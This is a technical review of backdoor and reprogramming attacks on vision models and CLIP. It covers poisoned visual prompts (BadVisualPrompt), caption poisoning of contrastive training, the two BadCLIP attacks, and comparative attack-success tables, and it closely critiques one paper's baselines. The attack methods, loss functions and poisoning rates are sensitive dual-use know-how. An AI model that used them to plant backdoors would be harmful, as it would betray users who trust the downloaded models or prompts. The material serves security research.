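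The network still answers with one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, so the new task also needs a label mapping $h$. Elsayed and colleagues simply assigned the first ten ImageNet labels to the ten digits. In an easier test, where the network had to count squares, "ostrich" meant ten squares. They then adjusted $W$ to minimise

$$-\log \Pr\big(h(y) \mid X_{\text{adv}}\big) + \mu \lVert W \rVert^2$$

The first term is small when the network gives a high probability to the ImageNet label that stands for the correct digit $y$. The second penalises extreme values in the border. Minimising this loss by gradient descent requires access to the network's weights, but anyone who can submit images to the network can use the finished border.

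| New task | Networks | Test accuracy across six networks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Counting squares | Trained on ImageNet | 97.6 to 99.99 |
| MNIST digits | Trained on ImageNet | 95.0 to 97.5 |
| MNIST digits with shuffled pixels | Trained on ImageNet | 96.8 to 97.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Trained on ImageNet | 58.6 to 69.1 |
| MNIST digits | Untrained, with random weights | 10.3 to 93.3 |

The CIFAR-10 accuracies are far better than guessing but well below those of networks trained for the task. Shuffling the digits' pixels destroyed their shapes but hardly affected accuracy, so reprogramming does not require the new images to resemble the photographs the network has learned to classify.

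Five of the six untrained networks scored below 50%. Elsayed and colleagues concluded that a network's original training matters, though they suspected that badly scaled random weights might be the real obstacle. Englert and Lazić found evidence for this suspicion in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022). They gave suitable starting values to the batch normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through a network. With the right balance between image and border, untrained networks of six architectures then came close to the trained networks' accuracy on MNIST.

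### Why the model has to be nonlinear

A purely linear model can't be given a new task in this way. Let $x$ be the image and $\theta$ the program around it. The score for class $c$ is then

$$s_c = v_c \cdot x + u_c \cdot \theta$$

where $v_c$ and $u_c$ are the model's fixed weights for the image area and the border. The second term is the same for every image. The program can therefore make the model favour one class over another, but it can't change how the model weighs the pixels of the image.

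Deep networks are different because their neurons are nonlinear. A common type outputs $\max(0, z)$, where $z$ is a weighted sum of its inputs. If $z$ is 2 on one image and 3 on another, a program that lowers $z$ by 5 makes the neuron output 0 on both. Switching the neuron off in this way changes how the network processes images.

Englert and Lazić use this mechanism in a proof about two-layer networks with random weights. Their program leaves alone the neurons that help with the new task and suppresses those that interfere. On a simple two-class task, accuracy can come as close to 100% as desired if the network is large enough and has no more hidden neurons than inputs. They also prove that training such a network on certain datasets can reduce its accuracy after reprogramming to chance, so training does not always make a network easier to reprogram.

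### Visual prompts

Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models*, treat adversarial reprogramming as a form of prompting, the practice of steering a frozen language model through its input. They call the learned pattern a visual prompt. They enlarge the image to the full 224 × 224 pixels and add the prompt on top, instead of surrounding a small image with a border. Their best design is a frame 30 pixels wide, with 69,840 adjustable numbers.

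CLIP can compare an image with sentences such as "This is a photo of a cat", so it doesn't need an arbitrary label mapping. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 89.0% without a visual prompt and 94.2% with one. Training a linear layer on CLIP's frozen features gave 95.0%, and fine-tuning the whole model gave 95.8%. The effect of a prompt varied greatly between datasets. It raised accuracy from 5.1% to 88.4% on the house numbers in SVHN, but lowered it from 85.9% to 85.0% on photographs of pets.

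Visual prompts worked much worse on three models without a text network. Their accuracy, averaged over twelve datasets, was more than 40 points below that of a trained linear layer. These models had to use an arbitrary label mapping like the one Elsayed and colleagues used, which may explain part of the gap.

### How reprogramming becomes a backdoor

Reprogramming is not a backdoor, because the model is unaltered and contains no hidden response to a trigger. The learned pattern appears on every image, and the answer still depends on what the image shows, whereas a trigger forces one target label. Elsayed and colleagues worried mainly about stolen computing power. For example, someone might make an online photo service's classifier solve the visual puzzles that websites use to keep out bots.

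An attacker can create a backdoor by training the added parts on poisoned data and supplying them to a victim. Let $F$ be the frozen model, $v$ the pattern added to every image and $g$ the mapping from the model's output to the new labels. With the trigger $T$ and target label $t$ defined as before, the attacker minimises

$$\min_{v,\,g} \; \sum_{(x,\,y)\,\in\, D_{\text{clean}}} \ell\big(g(F(x+v)),\, y\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{x \,\in\, D_{\text{poison}}} \ell\big(g(F(T(x)+v)),\, t\big)$$

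This is the BadNets loss with a weight $\lambda$ on the poisoned images, except that $F$ doesn't change. The attacker can train $v$, $g$ or both. In use, the system adds the prompt $v$ to every image, but only the attacker's images also contain the trigger. The victim can download $F$ from a trustworthy source, check it thoroughly and still end up with a backdoored classifier. Replacing the poisoned prompt or output mapping removes the backdoor.

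### The "Reprogram" baseline trains only an output layer

The "Reprogram" baseline of Guo and colleagues trains only $g$, a linear output layer on a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Their main text also mentions a trained input transformation, but according to their appendix they left it out. The baseline therefore lacks the learned pixel pattern that defines Elsayed and colleagues' method. Its ASR ranged from about 4% on ImageNet to 63% on GTSRB.

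A linear output layer can work only with the features that the frozen model already computes. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of features for an image, the layer gives class $c$ the score $w_c \cdot \phi(x) + b_c$. The trigger changes the features by

$$d(x) = \phi(T(x)) - \phi(x)$$

and therefore changes the target's lead over class $c$ by

$$(w_t - w_c) \cdot d(x)$$

Training can change the weights $w$ but not $d(x)$. If the trigger does not change the frozen model's features, $d(x)$ is zero and every triggered image gets the same label as its clean original. If the trigger changes the features in a different direction on each image, no single set of weights can make those changes reliably favor the target label.

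The trigger's effect on a feature must also be large compared with the feature's normal variation between images. If the feature responds only weakly to the trigger, as with an arbitrary logo in TrojanNN, it would need such a large weight that its normal variation would make the classifier mislabel clean images.

Guo and colleagues did not measure how their ViT's features responded to the trigger, so this explanation remains an inference, but their fine-tuning baseline supports it. With the same pretraining and training procedure but trainable model weights, the attack worked on all three datasets. The poisoned images were therefore good enough to teach the backdoor, and the frozen features were probably the obstacle, since a network trained to recognise objects is unlikely to respond strongly to a small patch in a corner.

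BadEncoder instead changes the features so that an honestly trained output layer responds to the trigger. Changing the features does not guarantee success. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) found that the trigger could fool a poisoned CLIP-style model that classified by class names, but not a linear layer trained on the same model's features.

### BadVisualPrompt: poisoning the input pattern

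*Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) presents BadVisualPrompt, an attack that trains $v$ and leaves the label mapping fixed. It assumes that a customer sends labelled images to a company, which returns a visual prompt to use with a public pretrained model. A malicious company can stamp a trigger on some of the images, change their labels and train the prompt on the altered dataset.

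The prompt is a frame 30 pixels wide, as in the work of Bahng and colleagues. The trigger is a small black-and-white patch in the bottom right corner, 2 × 2 pixels on a CIFAR-10 image before enlargement. With 5% of the training images poisoned and "automobile" as the target label, the results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Frozen model | Clean accuracy, honest / poisoned prompt (%) | ASR, honest / poisoned prompt (%) |
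|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k | 54.99 / 54.75 | 9.33 / 99.94 |
| Big Transfer, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-21k | 61.91 / 62.45 | 10.56 / 100.00 |
| ResNeXt trained on Instagram photographs | 64.22 / 63.07 | 9.91 / 99.50 |
| CLIP with a ViT image encoder | 92.94 / 92.95 | 9.93 / 99.99 |

With honest prompts, the ASR was close to the 10% floor for CIFAR-10, while poisoned prompts raised it to at least 99.5% on all four models. The CLIP result is the most worrying in practice, since few customers would accept a CIFAR-10 classifier that is right only 55% to 64% of the time. The poisoned CLIP system was as accurate as the honest one to within 0.01 points, or one test image.

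Huang and colleagues found similar success rates on SVHN and EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images. The largest loss of clean accuracy in the single-target tests was 3.2 points, for the Instagram model on SVHN. They also trained prompts with three target labels, each activated by a trigger in a different place. Most of these attacks had an ASR above 95%, but on EuroSAT the ResNet-50 reached only 78.5%. Most of the shortfall came from one label, the class with the fewest training images.

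The prompt still depends on how the frozen model responds to the trigger. CLIP was usually the easiest model to attack, but not when the trigger was very small. On EuroSAT, a 2 × 2 patch of black and white pixels had an ASR of only 13.80%, compared with 98.65% for an all-white patch of the same size. The researchers suggest that CLIP has trouble learning from a trigger that is both tiny and relatively complex.

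Training a prompt takes a fair amount of compute, even though the prompt is small. It took about 7 hours for CIFAR-10, 11 for SVHN and 3 for EuroSAT. Every update has to calculate gradients back through the entire frozen model to determine how each pixel of the prompt should change, whereas training a linear output layer requires only the model's features.

A victim who suspects the prompt can stop using it, but how much accuracy they lose depends on the model and the task. Huang and colleagues found that CLIP kept its accuracy after they deleted the entire prompt, because it can still classify by class names. On SVHN, however, Bahng and colleagues measured an accuracy of only 5.1% for CLIP without a visual prompt, so removing the prompt there would remove the backdoor but leave the user without a usable classifier.

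### Prompts inside a vision transformer

Huang and colleagues did not attack a ViT trained only on labelled images, like the one in the "Reprogram" baseline, but Yang, Bai and colleagues did in *Not All Prompts Are Secure* (2024). Their prompt consisted of 50 learned embeddings inserted alongside those of the image patches, rather than changes to pixels. The ViT's attention mechanism can then relate the prompt directly to the patch that contains the trigger.

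As a baseline for its new attack, the paper trained these prompts on BadNets-style poisoned data for 17 tasks, with 800 training images each. The frozen ViT had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 88.53%, but average clean accuracy fell from 61.48% to 52.55%. The attack did worst on Caltech101, a collection of object photographs, where ASR was 50.93% and clean accuracy fell from 83.89% to 46.11%.

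These results suggest that poisoned prompts can plant a stronger backdoor in a frozen ViT than Guo and colleagues' output layer did. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different tasks and amounts of data. Clean accuracy fell by nearly 9 points, much more than in the BadVisualPrompt experiments, perhaps because 800 images are too few to learn both a new task and a backdoor well.

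### The distance between trigger and prompt

In an ordinary BadNets attack, the network can learn to detect a trigger wherever the attacker puts it. A visual prompt leaves the network frozen, so it can't add a new detector and has to change how the network responds to the trigger. This proved difficult when the trigger was far from the prompt.

Huang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a larger trigger, which measured 28 × 28 pixels after enlargement. They moved it diagonally away from the top left corner and trained a new prompt for each position. Besides the frame, they tried a stripe of 30 × 224 pixels and a square patch of 80 × 80. Each cell below gives the ASR, followed by the gap between trigger and prompt in pixels:

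| Prompt shape | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | 100.00% (0) | 99.95% (0) | 84.08% (26) | 17.76% (54) |
| Stripe | 99.93% (0) | 68.07% (19) | 19.48% (68) | 20.85% (117) |
| Patch | 99.98% (0) | 99.98% (0) | 21.64% (18) | 20.92% (67) |

With the frame, ASR fell from 84.08% to 17.76% as the gap grew from 26 to 54 pixels, while clean accuracy stayed between 52% and 55%. The attack worked nearly every time whether the frame covered the whole trigger, as in the first position, or only about a seventh of it, as in the second.

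Factors other than distance also matter, since the patch failed at a gap of 18 pixels while the frame still worked fairly well at 26. The frame has more than three times as many pixels as either of the other shapes and borders the trigger on two sides. It also gave much better clean accuracy, about 54% versus 30% to 34%, so it was a stronger prompt overall.

The argument about linear models offers a likely explanation. In a linear model, the contributions of the prompt and the trigger add up, so no prompt can change the trigger's effect on the scores. A prompt can change that effect only if both feed into the same nonlinear neuron. In a convolutional network, no early filter covers both the trigger and a distant prompt, so their effects can combine only in later layers, after the network has processed them separately.

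CLIP fits this explanation. When Huang and colleagues placed a trigger in the centre of the image, ASR dropped sharply on the three convolutional models but not on CLIP, whose image encoder was a ViT. Attention can connect distant patches from the first layer. But CLIP also differs from the other models in its training data and its use of class names, so the experiment doesn't prove that attention is the reason.

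The limitation matters most to attackers who use physical triggers. A sticker on a traffic sign appears wherever the sign is in the photograph, often far from the edge. Enlarging a central trigger to 8 × 8 pixels, or poisoning 15% of the images, raised the ResNet-50's ASR to only about 33%. Giving the poisoned images more weight in the loss helped, but it substantially reduced clean accuracy.

Optimising the trigger together with the prompt worked better. With a central trigger of 4 × 4 pixels, ASR reached 61.56% on the ResNet-50, 92.96% on the Instagram model, 96.40% on Big Transfer and 99.94% on CLIP, and clean accuracy hardly changed. Part of this success comes from the trigger alone, which acts somewhat like a universal adversarial perturbation. With a clean prompt, the optimised trigger had an ASR of 26.60% on the ResNet-50, well above the 10% floor. On CLIP it was 9.97%, so the poisoned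 prompt accounts for nearly all of the effect there.

A poisoned prompt does not work against victims who train their own. *BADBONE* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore poisons the frozen model, so that the backdoor activates only when an image has both the trigger and a prompt learned by the victim. It reports an ASR of 98.66% for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

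## Backdoors in CLIP models

A BadNets attacker stamps a trigger on an image and changes its label. CLIP's training images, mostly from the web, have captions instead of labels, and users choose the class names only after training. An attacker can change an image's caption or tamper with the embeddings that CLIP compares when it classifies an image.

### From labels to captions

CLIP's image encoder $f$ turns a picture $x_i$ into an embedding $v_i = f(x_i)$, and its text encoder $g$ turns the caption $c_i$ into an embedding $u_i = g(c_i)$. Training takes a batch of $N$ pairs and compares every picture with every caption. The similarity $s(v_i, u_j)$ should be high when the picture and caption belong together and low otherwise. Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *BadCLIP++*, write this contrastive loss as

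$$L = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[-\log\frac{e^{s(v_i,u_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s(v_i,u_j)/\tau}} \;-\; \log\frac{e^{s(u_i,v_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s(u_i,v_j)/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability that CLIP picks the right caption for picture $i$ from all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability that it picks the right picture for caption $i$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect these probabilities.

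To classify an image $x$, the user writes a caption $c_k$ for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and CLIP chooses the class with the highest probability:

$$\Pr(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{s(f(x),\,g(c_k))/\tau}}{\sum_m e^{s(f(x),\,g(c_m))/\tau}}$$

This is called zero-shot classification because the user needs no labelled examples. A user with labelled examples can instead train an ordinary output layer, or head, on the image embeddings, without using the text encoder.

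A poisoned pair enters the loss like any other pair. In an example from *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attacker stamps a trigger on a picture captioned "A deer with a white background" and changes the caption to "An image of cat". If this is pair $p$ in the batch, then

$$v_p = f(T(x_p)), \qquad u_p = g(\text{"An image of cat"})$$

The false caption does the job of the false label in BadNets, and *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning* (2024) calls it a proxy caption for the target class. Its effect on the triggered picture follows from the first term of the loss. If $s$ is a dot product, a training step pushes $v_p$ in the direction

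$$u_p - \sum_j q_j u_j$$

where $q_j$ is the probability that CLIP currently gives to caption $j$ for this picture. The picture's embedding moves towards the cat caption and away from the captions that CLIP currently prefers. The push is strong at first, when CLIP still sees a deer, and fades as $q_p$ approaches 1.

### Three hundred pairs in three million

Nicholas Carlini and Andreas Terzis first demonstrated this attack in 2021, in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*. They trained CLIP models from scratch, with a ResNet-50 image encoder, on Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3 million captioned pictures from the web. The trigger was a 16 × 16 pixel checkerboard patch, which covers less than 1% of a 224 × 224 image. With 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the dataset, the attack had an ASR of about 50% in zero-shot classification. The poisoned models showed no statistically significant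 loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

An ASR of 50% is low by the standards of BadNets, but the poisoning rate was 0.01%, compared with the 10% common in BadNets experiments. Making the model misclassify one particular image without a trigger was even easier, and three poisoned pairs achieved this 40% of the time.

Backdooring CLIP poses a problem that BadNets doesn't have, because training can bring a triggered picture and its false caption together by moving the picture's embedding, the caption's embedding or both. If only the caption's embedding moves, the picture's embedding stays the same and the attack fails. Carlini and Terzis therefore searched the dataset for many different captions containing the target class's name and attached them to triggered pictures. Changing the model's response to the trigger is then simpler than changing the embeddings of all those captions. Some captions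 were poor matches, such as one about a basketball hoop on the side of a house when the target was "basketball", but the attack still worked.

As a result, triggered images clustered tightly. Two unrelated images normally had a similarity of about 0.1, but the similarity rose to 0.78 when both contained the trigger.

Estimating the attack success rate required training 32 models for each setting, so for further tests the researchers measured the similarity between triggered images instead, which took less compute. With 300 poisoned pairs, the attack worked equally well on datasets of 50,000 and 3 million pairs, although the poisoning rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%, so the number of poisoned pairs mattered more than their share of the dataset. With 75 poisoned pairs, however, the attack weakened once the dataset exceeded a million pairs.

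Larger models were also easier to backdoor. The attack never worked on a model with 1 million parameters, worked sometimes at 5 million and consistently at 30 million. Guo and colleagues found the opposite with BadNets, where larger models needed more poisoned images. The two experiments differ in training method and range of model sizes, and Carlini and Terzis did not test the larger public versions of CLIP, such as ViT-L/14. Still, their result is direct evidence that a larger image model need not be harder to poison.

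### Two attacks called BadCLIP

The survey *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) credits Carlini and Terzis with laying the groundwork for later attacks, including some that optimise the trigger. Two such attacks, both named BadCLIP, appeared at the same computer vision conference in 2024, but they tamper with different parts of the model.

Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) poison contrastive training in *BadCLIP*. Their attacker first uses a clean CLIP model to compute a trigger that moves images towards the target class in the shared embedding space. The method is described as "dual-embedding guided" because the trigger is meant to bring images close to both captions and real pictures of the target class. The attacker then trains CLIP on triggered images paired with false captions. As in TrojanNN, the trigger exploits something the model already responds to, so the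 poisoned training has less to change. The researchers designed the attack to survive later fine-tuning on clean data.

Bai, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *BadCLIP*, leave both encoders frozen and poison prompt learning. This technique replaces the words around a class name, such as "a photo of a", with learned numbers. In the version they attack, a small network $h$ computes these numbers separately for each image. With $n_k$ as the name of class $k$, the classifier becomes

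$$\Pr(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{s(f(x),\,g(h(x),\,n_k))/\tau}}{\sum_m e^{s(f(x),\,g(h(x),\,n_m))/\tau}}$$

The text embeddings on the right-hand side now depend on the image. The attacker trains $h$ to give correct answers on clean images and the target label on triggered ones, and at the same time optimises the trigger, which is faint noise over the whole image. Bai and colleagues report an ASR above 99% in most cases across 11 datasets, with clean accuracy similar to that of prompt learning without a backdoor.

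Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP-Inspector*, found that the trigger barely moved the image embeddings in such a model, and those of clean and triggered images largely overlapped. But the outputs of $h$ for triggered images clustered tightly, which shifted the text embeddings enough to make the target class win. This attack therefore works mostly by moving the text embeddings towards the image embedding, whereas Carlini and Terzis needed the trigger to move the image embedding.

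Liang, Zhu and colleagues change the encoders, so other systems that use them can inherit the backdoor. Bai and colleagues put the backdoor in the network $h$ instead, so a user who discards $h$ and writes ordinary captions is left with the original CLIP model.

### Baseline scores by encoder

The name of a CLIP image encoder gives its type and size. ViT-B/16 is a "base" vision transformer that cuts an image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels. ViT-B/32 is similar but uses 32 × 32 patches, and ViT-L/14 is a "large" transformer with 14 × 14 patches. Recent studies have run BadNets and other established attacks on some of these encoders, often to create backdoored models for testing a defence.

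Besides BadNets, they commonly use Blended, which mixes a semi-transparent pattern into the image, and WaNet, which warps the image slightly. Several also include an attack called "Trojan" and cite the original TrojanNN paper. The table gives results from Chen and colleagues, Hu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *C² Attack*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, and Jindal and colleagues, all before any defence:

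| Encoder and study | What the attacker trained | Test | Attack | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy, unattacked / attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Chen and colleagues | Both encoders, on captions | Zero-shot, ImageNet-1k | BadNets | 100 | 59.69 / 58.69 |
| | | | Blended | 100 | 59.69 / 59.56 |
| | | | Trojan | 93.11 | 59.69 / 59.74 |
| | | | BadCLIP (Liang, Zhu and colleagues) | 98.85 | 59.69 / 58.60 |
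| ViT-B/16, Hu and colleagues | Last nine layers of the image encoder and a new head, on labels | Trained head, CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 100 | 98.1 / 96.9 |
| | | | Blended | 98.7 | 98.1 / 97.4 |
| | | | Trojan | 100 | 98.1 / 95.7 |
| | | | BadCLIP (Bai and colleagues) | 99.6 | 98.1 / 96.2 |
| ViT-B/16, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | CLIP, on captions | Zero-shot or trained head, STL-10 | BadNets | 98.18 | not reported / 91.13 |
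| | | | Blended | 97.34 | not reported / 90.56 |
| ViT-B/16, Jindal and colleagues | Only the prompt network | Learned prompts, average of ten datasets | Blended | 99.73 | about 80 / 81.69 |
| | | | WaNet | 92.99 | about 80 / 82.08 |
| | | | BadCLIP (Bai and colleagues) | 98.48 | about 80 / 81.76 |

All these attacks had an ASR above 92%, and where the studies allow a comparison, the largest loss of clean accuracy was 2.4 points. The table can't show whether one encoder is easier to attack than another, because the datasets, poisoning rates and training methods all differ.

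Chen and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of the pairs in Conceptual Captions, with "banana" as the target class, and excluded banana images when measuring the attack success rate (ASR). They almost certainly started from the public CLIP model, although they describe the process as pre-training. Their unattacked model scored 59.69% on ImageNet, almost the same as the 59.51% that Guo and colleagues measured for the public ResNet-50 version. They used a learning rate of 0.000001, as Jia and colleagues did when fine-tuning CLIP for BadEncoder, and their ten epochs at that rate would hardly train a network from random weights. Their results therefore belong with poisoned fine-tuning, and the 2021 experiments remain the clearest case of poisoned training from scratch.

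Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a public ViT-B/16 for a single epoch on CIFAR-10. Their main text gives a poisoning rate of 1%, but their appendix gives 99%. The lower figure is far more plausible, since a model trained on 99% false labels would be unlikely to keep a clean accuracy of 97%. The attacks remained strong on harder datasets, where BadNets had an ASR of 96.1% on CIFAR-100 and 96.2% on Tiny ImageNet and lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 and 2.3 points respectively. Their "Trojan" trigger is a small mosaic pattern, and their attacker has all the training data, so this baseline resembles the simplified versions of TrojanNN more than the original.

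The STL-10 results come from a model fine-tuned with 10% of the images poisoned. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested both zero-shot classification and a trained linear layer, but do not state which produced these scores. They also report an ASR of 93.18% and a clean accuracy of 61.56% for BadNets on "ImageNet", which they define as Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. That accuracy would be surprisingly low for ten such classes but normal for CLIP on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so it is unclear what the figure measures.

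In the prompt-learning study, the attacker poisoned 10% of a small training set of 16 images per class. The clean accuracy of about 80% for unattacked models is calculated from the study's overall averages, and it suggests that these three attacks did not reduce clean accuracy. A fourth attack, SIBA, which uses a sparse and nearly invisible trigger, did worse, with an ASR of 66.30% and a clean accuracy of 75.91%.

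Evidence for the other two encoders is thinner. *Perturb and Recover* (2024) tested BadNets-style and Blended-style attacks on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, and regular patterns such as stripes worked about as well as random noise on both. Hu and colleagues report an ASR of 100% on ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, but for their own attack, whose trigger is a concept already present in the picture. The trigger concept and the target label in that test were both "airplane", so a classifier without a backdoor could have scored nearly as well. We can infer little from this result about how these encoders respond to BadNets.

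The same researchers did use BadNets on a ViT-L/14 to study what the backdoor changes. They picked four attention heads, the components that relate patches to one another, and listed the five concepts that best described each head's output. In a model fine-tuned without the backdoor, 17 of the 20 concepts stayed the same when they added the trigger. In the backdoored model only 6 did, and five of those belonged to a single head that the trigger did not affect. Because the researchers examined only four heads, the result illustrates the backdoor's effect but can't show how much of the network it involves.

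### Whether the baselines can run on CLIP

Guo and colleagues left the CLIP columns for BadNets, fine-tuning, reprogramming and TrojanNet blank because, they wrote, the multimodal dataset was "intractable to poison". This is a reasonable description of CLIP's original training set, since OpenAI never released its roughly 400 million image-text pairs and nobody can alter the data behind a model that has already been trained.

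An attacker could still publish poisoned pictures and captions on the web before someone trains the next such model. At the 0.01% rate used by Carlini and Terzis, the attacker would need to poison 40,000 pairs in a dataset of 400 million. Far fewer might be enough if the attack's success depends more on the number of poisoned pairs than on their share of the dataset, but this is a guess, because their largest dataset for backdoors was more than a hundred times smaller.

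Researchers can run a baseline without OpenAI's data, though, by training a smaller CLIP model from scratch on a public dataset, as Carlini and Terzis did three years before Guo and colleagues' paper. Each of their models took about 100 GPU-hours, or half a day on eight GPUs. Guo and colleagues spent longer, 19.5 hours, fine-tuning a ViT on ImageNet, although the hardware may not be comparable.

Fine-tuning a public CLIP model is easier still. Chen and colleagues did it with captions on four consumer graphics cards. Hu and colleagues used labelled images instead of captions, with a classification head added to the image encoder. This is essentially the fine-tuning baseline that Guo and colleagues ran on their ViT, so the same poisoned CIFAR-10 images would have worked for CLIP. BadEncoder also backdoored CLIP in 2021, using unlabelled images and a few reference pictures.

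Reprogramming and TrojanNet don't need poisoned captions either. Guo and colleagues' version of reprogramming trains a linear output layer, which works on CLIP's image embeddings like any other features. BadVisualPrompt had already backdoored a frozen CLIP model with a poisoned visual prompt, the more complete form of reprogramming. TrojanNet's detector reads a few pixels and merges its output with the victim model's class probabilities, which zero-shot CLIP also produces.

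*Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists TrojanNet among its attacks on CLIP, alongside BadNets, TrojanNN and WaNet. But it describes the attacks as poisoning training images with a randomly placed patch, so its version of TrojanNet probably uses the original trigger without the separate detector. If so, it is another form of data poisoning, despite the name.

Guo and colleagues have a better argument in their threat model, which assumes an attacker with no training data and too little computing power to fine-tune a large model. Such an attacker could not use poisoned fine-tuning, however well it works. But this applies equally to the ViT, where they ran the fine-tuning baseline anyway. The CLIP columns therefore have blank cells because Guo and colleagues chose not to run those experiments, and the blanks are not evidence that the older attacks fail on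 CLIP.

Later results suggest what the missing cells might have contained. Guo and colleagues' attack adds a lookup table that replaces the image's embedding when it detects the trigger. On the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, it had an ASR of 100% on ImageNet. Clean accuracy did not change with a grey trigger and fell by 1.36 points with a white one. Chen and colleagues ran BadNets on what appears to be the same model, where it also had an ASR of 100% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.00 point. On this encoder, the newer attack's main advantage over BadNets is that it needs no training or poisoned data.

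## The four methods side by side on one vision transformer

Guo and colleagues tested BadNets, poisoned fine-tuning, reprogramming and TrojanNet on the same ViT architecture, but ran no baselines on CLIP. Their own attack, EDT, inserts a lookup table after the model's first encoding layer. When the patch at a preset position matches a stored trigger, the table replaces the embedding of the whole image with that of a picture from the target class. Otherwise, it changes nothing. They chose and ran the competing attacks themselves, so they had more reason to seek the best results for EDT than for the other attacks.

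Each cell below gives the attack success rate (ASR) and the clean accuracy after the attack, both as percentages, and the clean accuracy loss in percentage points.

| Attack on ViT | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 / 66.90 / 4.37 | 94.10 / 91.13 / 2.25 | not run |
| Fine-tuning | 97.60 / 98.52 / 0.08 | 98.32 / 97.50 / 0.10 | 98.73 / 78.47 / 1.84 |
| Reprogramming | 60.90 / 90.99 / 2.57 | 63.14 / 64.23 / 2.76 | 3.95 / 52.94 / 2.08 |
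| TrojanNet | 100 / 98.60 / 0.00 | 100 / 93.11 / 0.27 | 100 / 79.54 / 0.77 |
| EDT, grey trigger | 100 / 98.60 / 0.00 | 100 / 93.38 / 0.00 | 100 / 80.31 / 0.00 |
| EDT, white trigger | 100 / 97.92 / 0.68 | 100 / 91.50 / 1.88 | 100 / 79.09 / 1.21 |

TrojanNet did best of the four baselines, with an ASR of 100% on every dataset and an accuracy loss of at most 0.77 points. Fine-tuning came close on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB but lost more accuracy on ImageNet. BadNets had a higher ASR than fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 and a lower one on GTSRB. Reprogramming did far worse, probably because its frozen features responded too weakly to the trigger.

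TrojanNet matched EDT's zero loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, although Guo and colleagues write that the baselines fail to do so. On the other two datasets, EDT's advantage depended on the colour of its trigger. With a white trigger, EDT lost more accuracy than TrojanNet on all three datasets, including 1.21 points on ImageNet, or about 600 of the 50,000 validation images. The researchers explain that some ordinary photographs have a white area in the last patch, which sets off the backdoor by accident. Grey squares in that position are much rarer.

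### Accuracy before the attack

The results do not list the accuracy of each unattacked model, but adding the loss back to the clean accuracy recovers it:

| Attack on ViT | CIFAR-10 (%) | GTSRB (%) | ImageNet-1k (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 71.27 | 93.38 | not run |
| Fine-tuning | 98.60 | 97.60 | 80.31 |
| Reprogramming | 93.56 | 66.99 | 55.02 |
| TrojanNet | 98.60 | 93.38 | 80.31 |

The attacks share an architecture, but they did not all start from the same trained model. This matters most for BadNets on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy of 66.90% looks disastrous next to the 98.60% of the clean model behind the fine-tuning and TrojanNet results, but the gap has two parts:

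$$98.60 - 66.90 = \underbrace{(98.60 - 71.27)}_{27.33 \text{ points: training from scratch}} + \underbrace{(71.27 - 66.90)}_{4.37 \text{ points: poisoning}}$$

About 86% of the gap therefore existed before any trigger was added. The BadNets model was trained only on CIFAR-10, whereas the fine-tuned model had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

Vision transformers (ViTs) generally do badly when they are trained only on a small dataset. A convolutional network's small filters build in the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, but a ViT has to learn this from examples. *Understanding Why ViT Trains Badly on Small Datasets* (2023) trained a ViT and an 18-layer ResNet from scratch for 500 epochs. On CIFAR-10, the ViT reached 81.36% accuracy and the ResNet 92.8%. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, the ViT reached 54.31% and the ResNet 70.7%.

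*Powerful Design of Small Vision Transformer on CIFAR10* (2025) cites a similar figure of 80% for a very small ViT on CIFAR-10, and 96.41% for a ViT with added convolutions. Guo and colleagues may have used a training schedule that was too short or poorly suited to the task, since their clean model scored about ten points below the ordinary ViTs in these two papers. Either problem would lower a BadNets model's accuracy for reasons unrelated to the attack.

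The handicap can disappear on simpler images. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the ViT trained from scratch scored 95.17% and the ResNet 95.78%. *Understanding Why ViT Trains Badly on Small Datasets* attributes this result to the simplicity of the dataset. Traffic signs are also fairly simple, which would explain why the clean reference for BadNets is much higher on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10.

On GTSRB, BadNets, TrojanNet and EDT all have a clean reference accuracy of 93.38%, while fine-tuning has 97.60%. The most likely explanation is that Guo and colleagues attached TrojanNet and EDT to a ViT trained from scratch on traffic signs, although on CIFAR-10 they evidently used a fine-tuned one. They might instead have compared BadNets with the wrong clean model. In either case, fine-tuning's higher clean accuracy on GTSRB, 97.50% against 93.11% for TrojanNet, reflects a better starting model.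 The attack lowered accuracy by 0.10 points with fine-tuning and 0.27 with TrojanNet.

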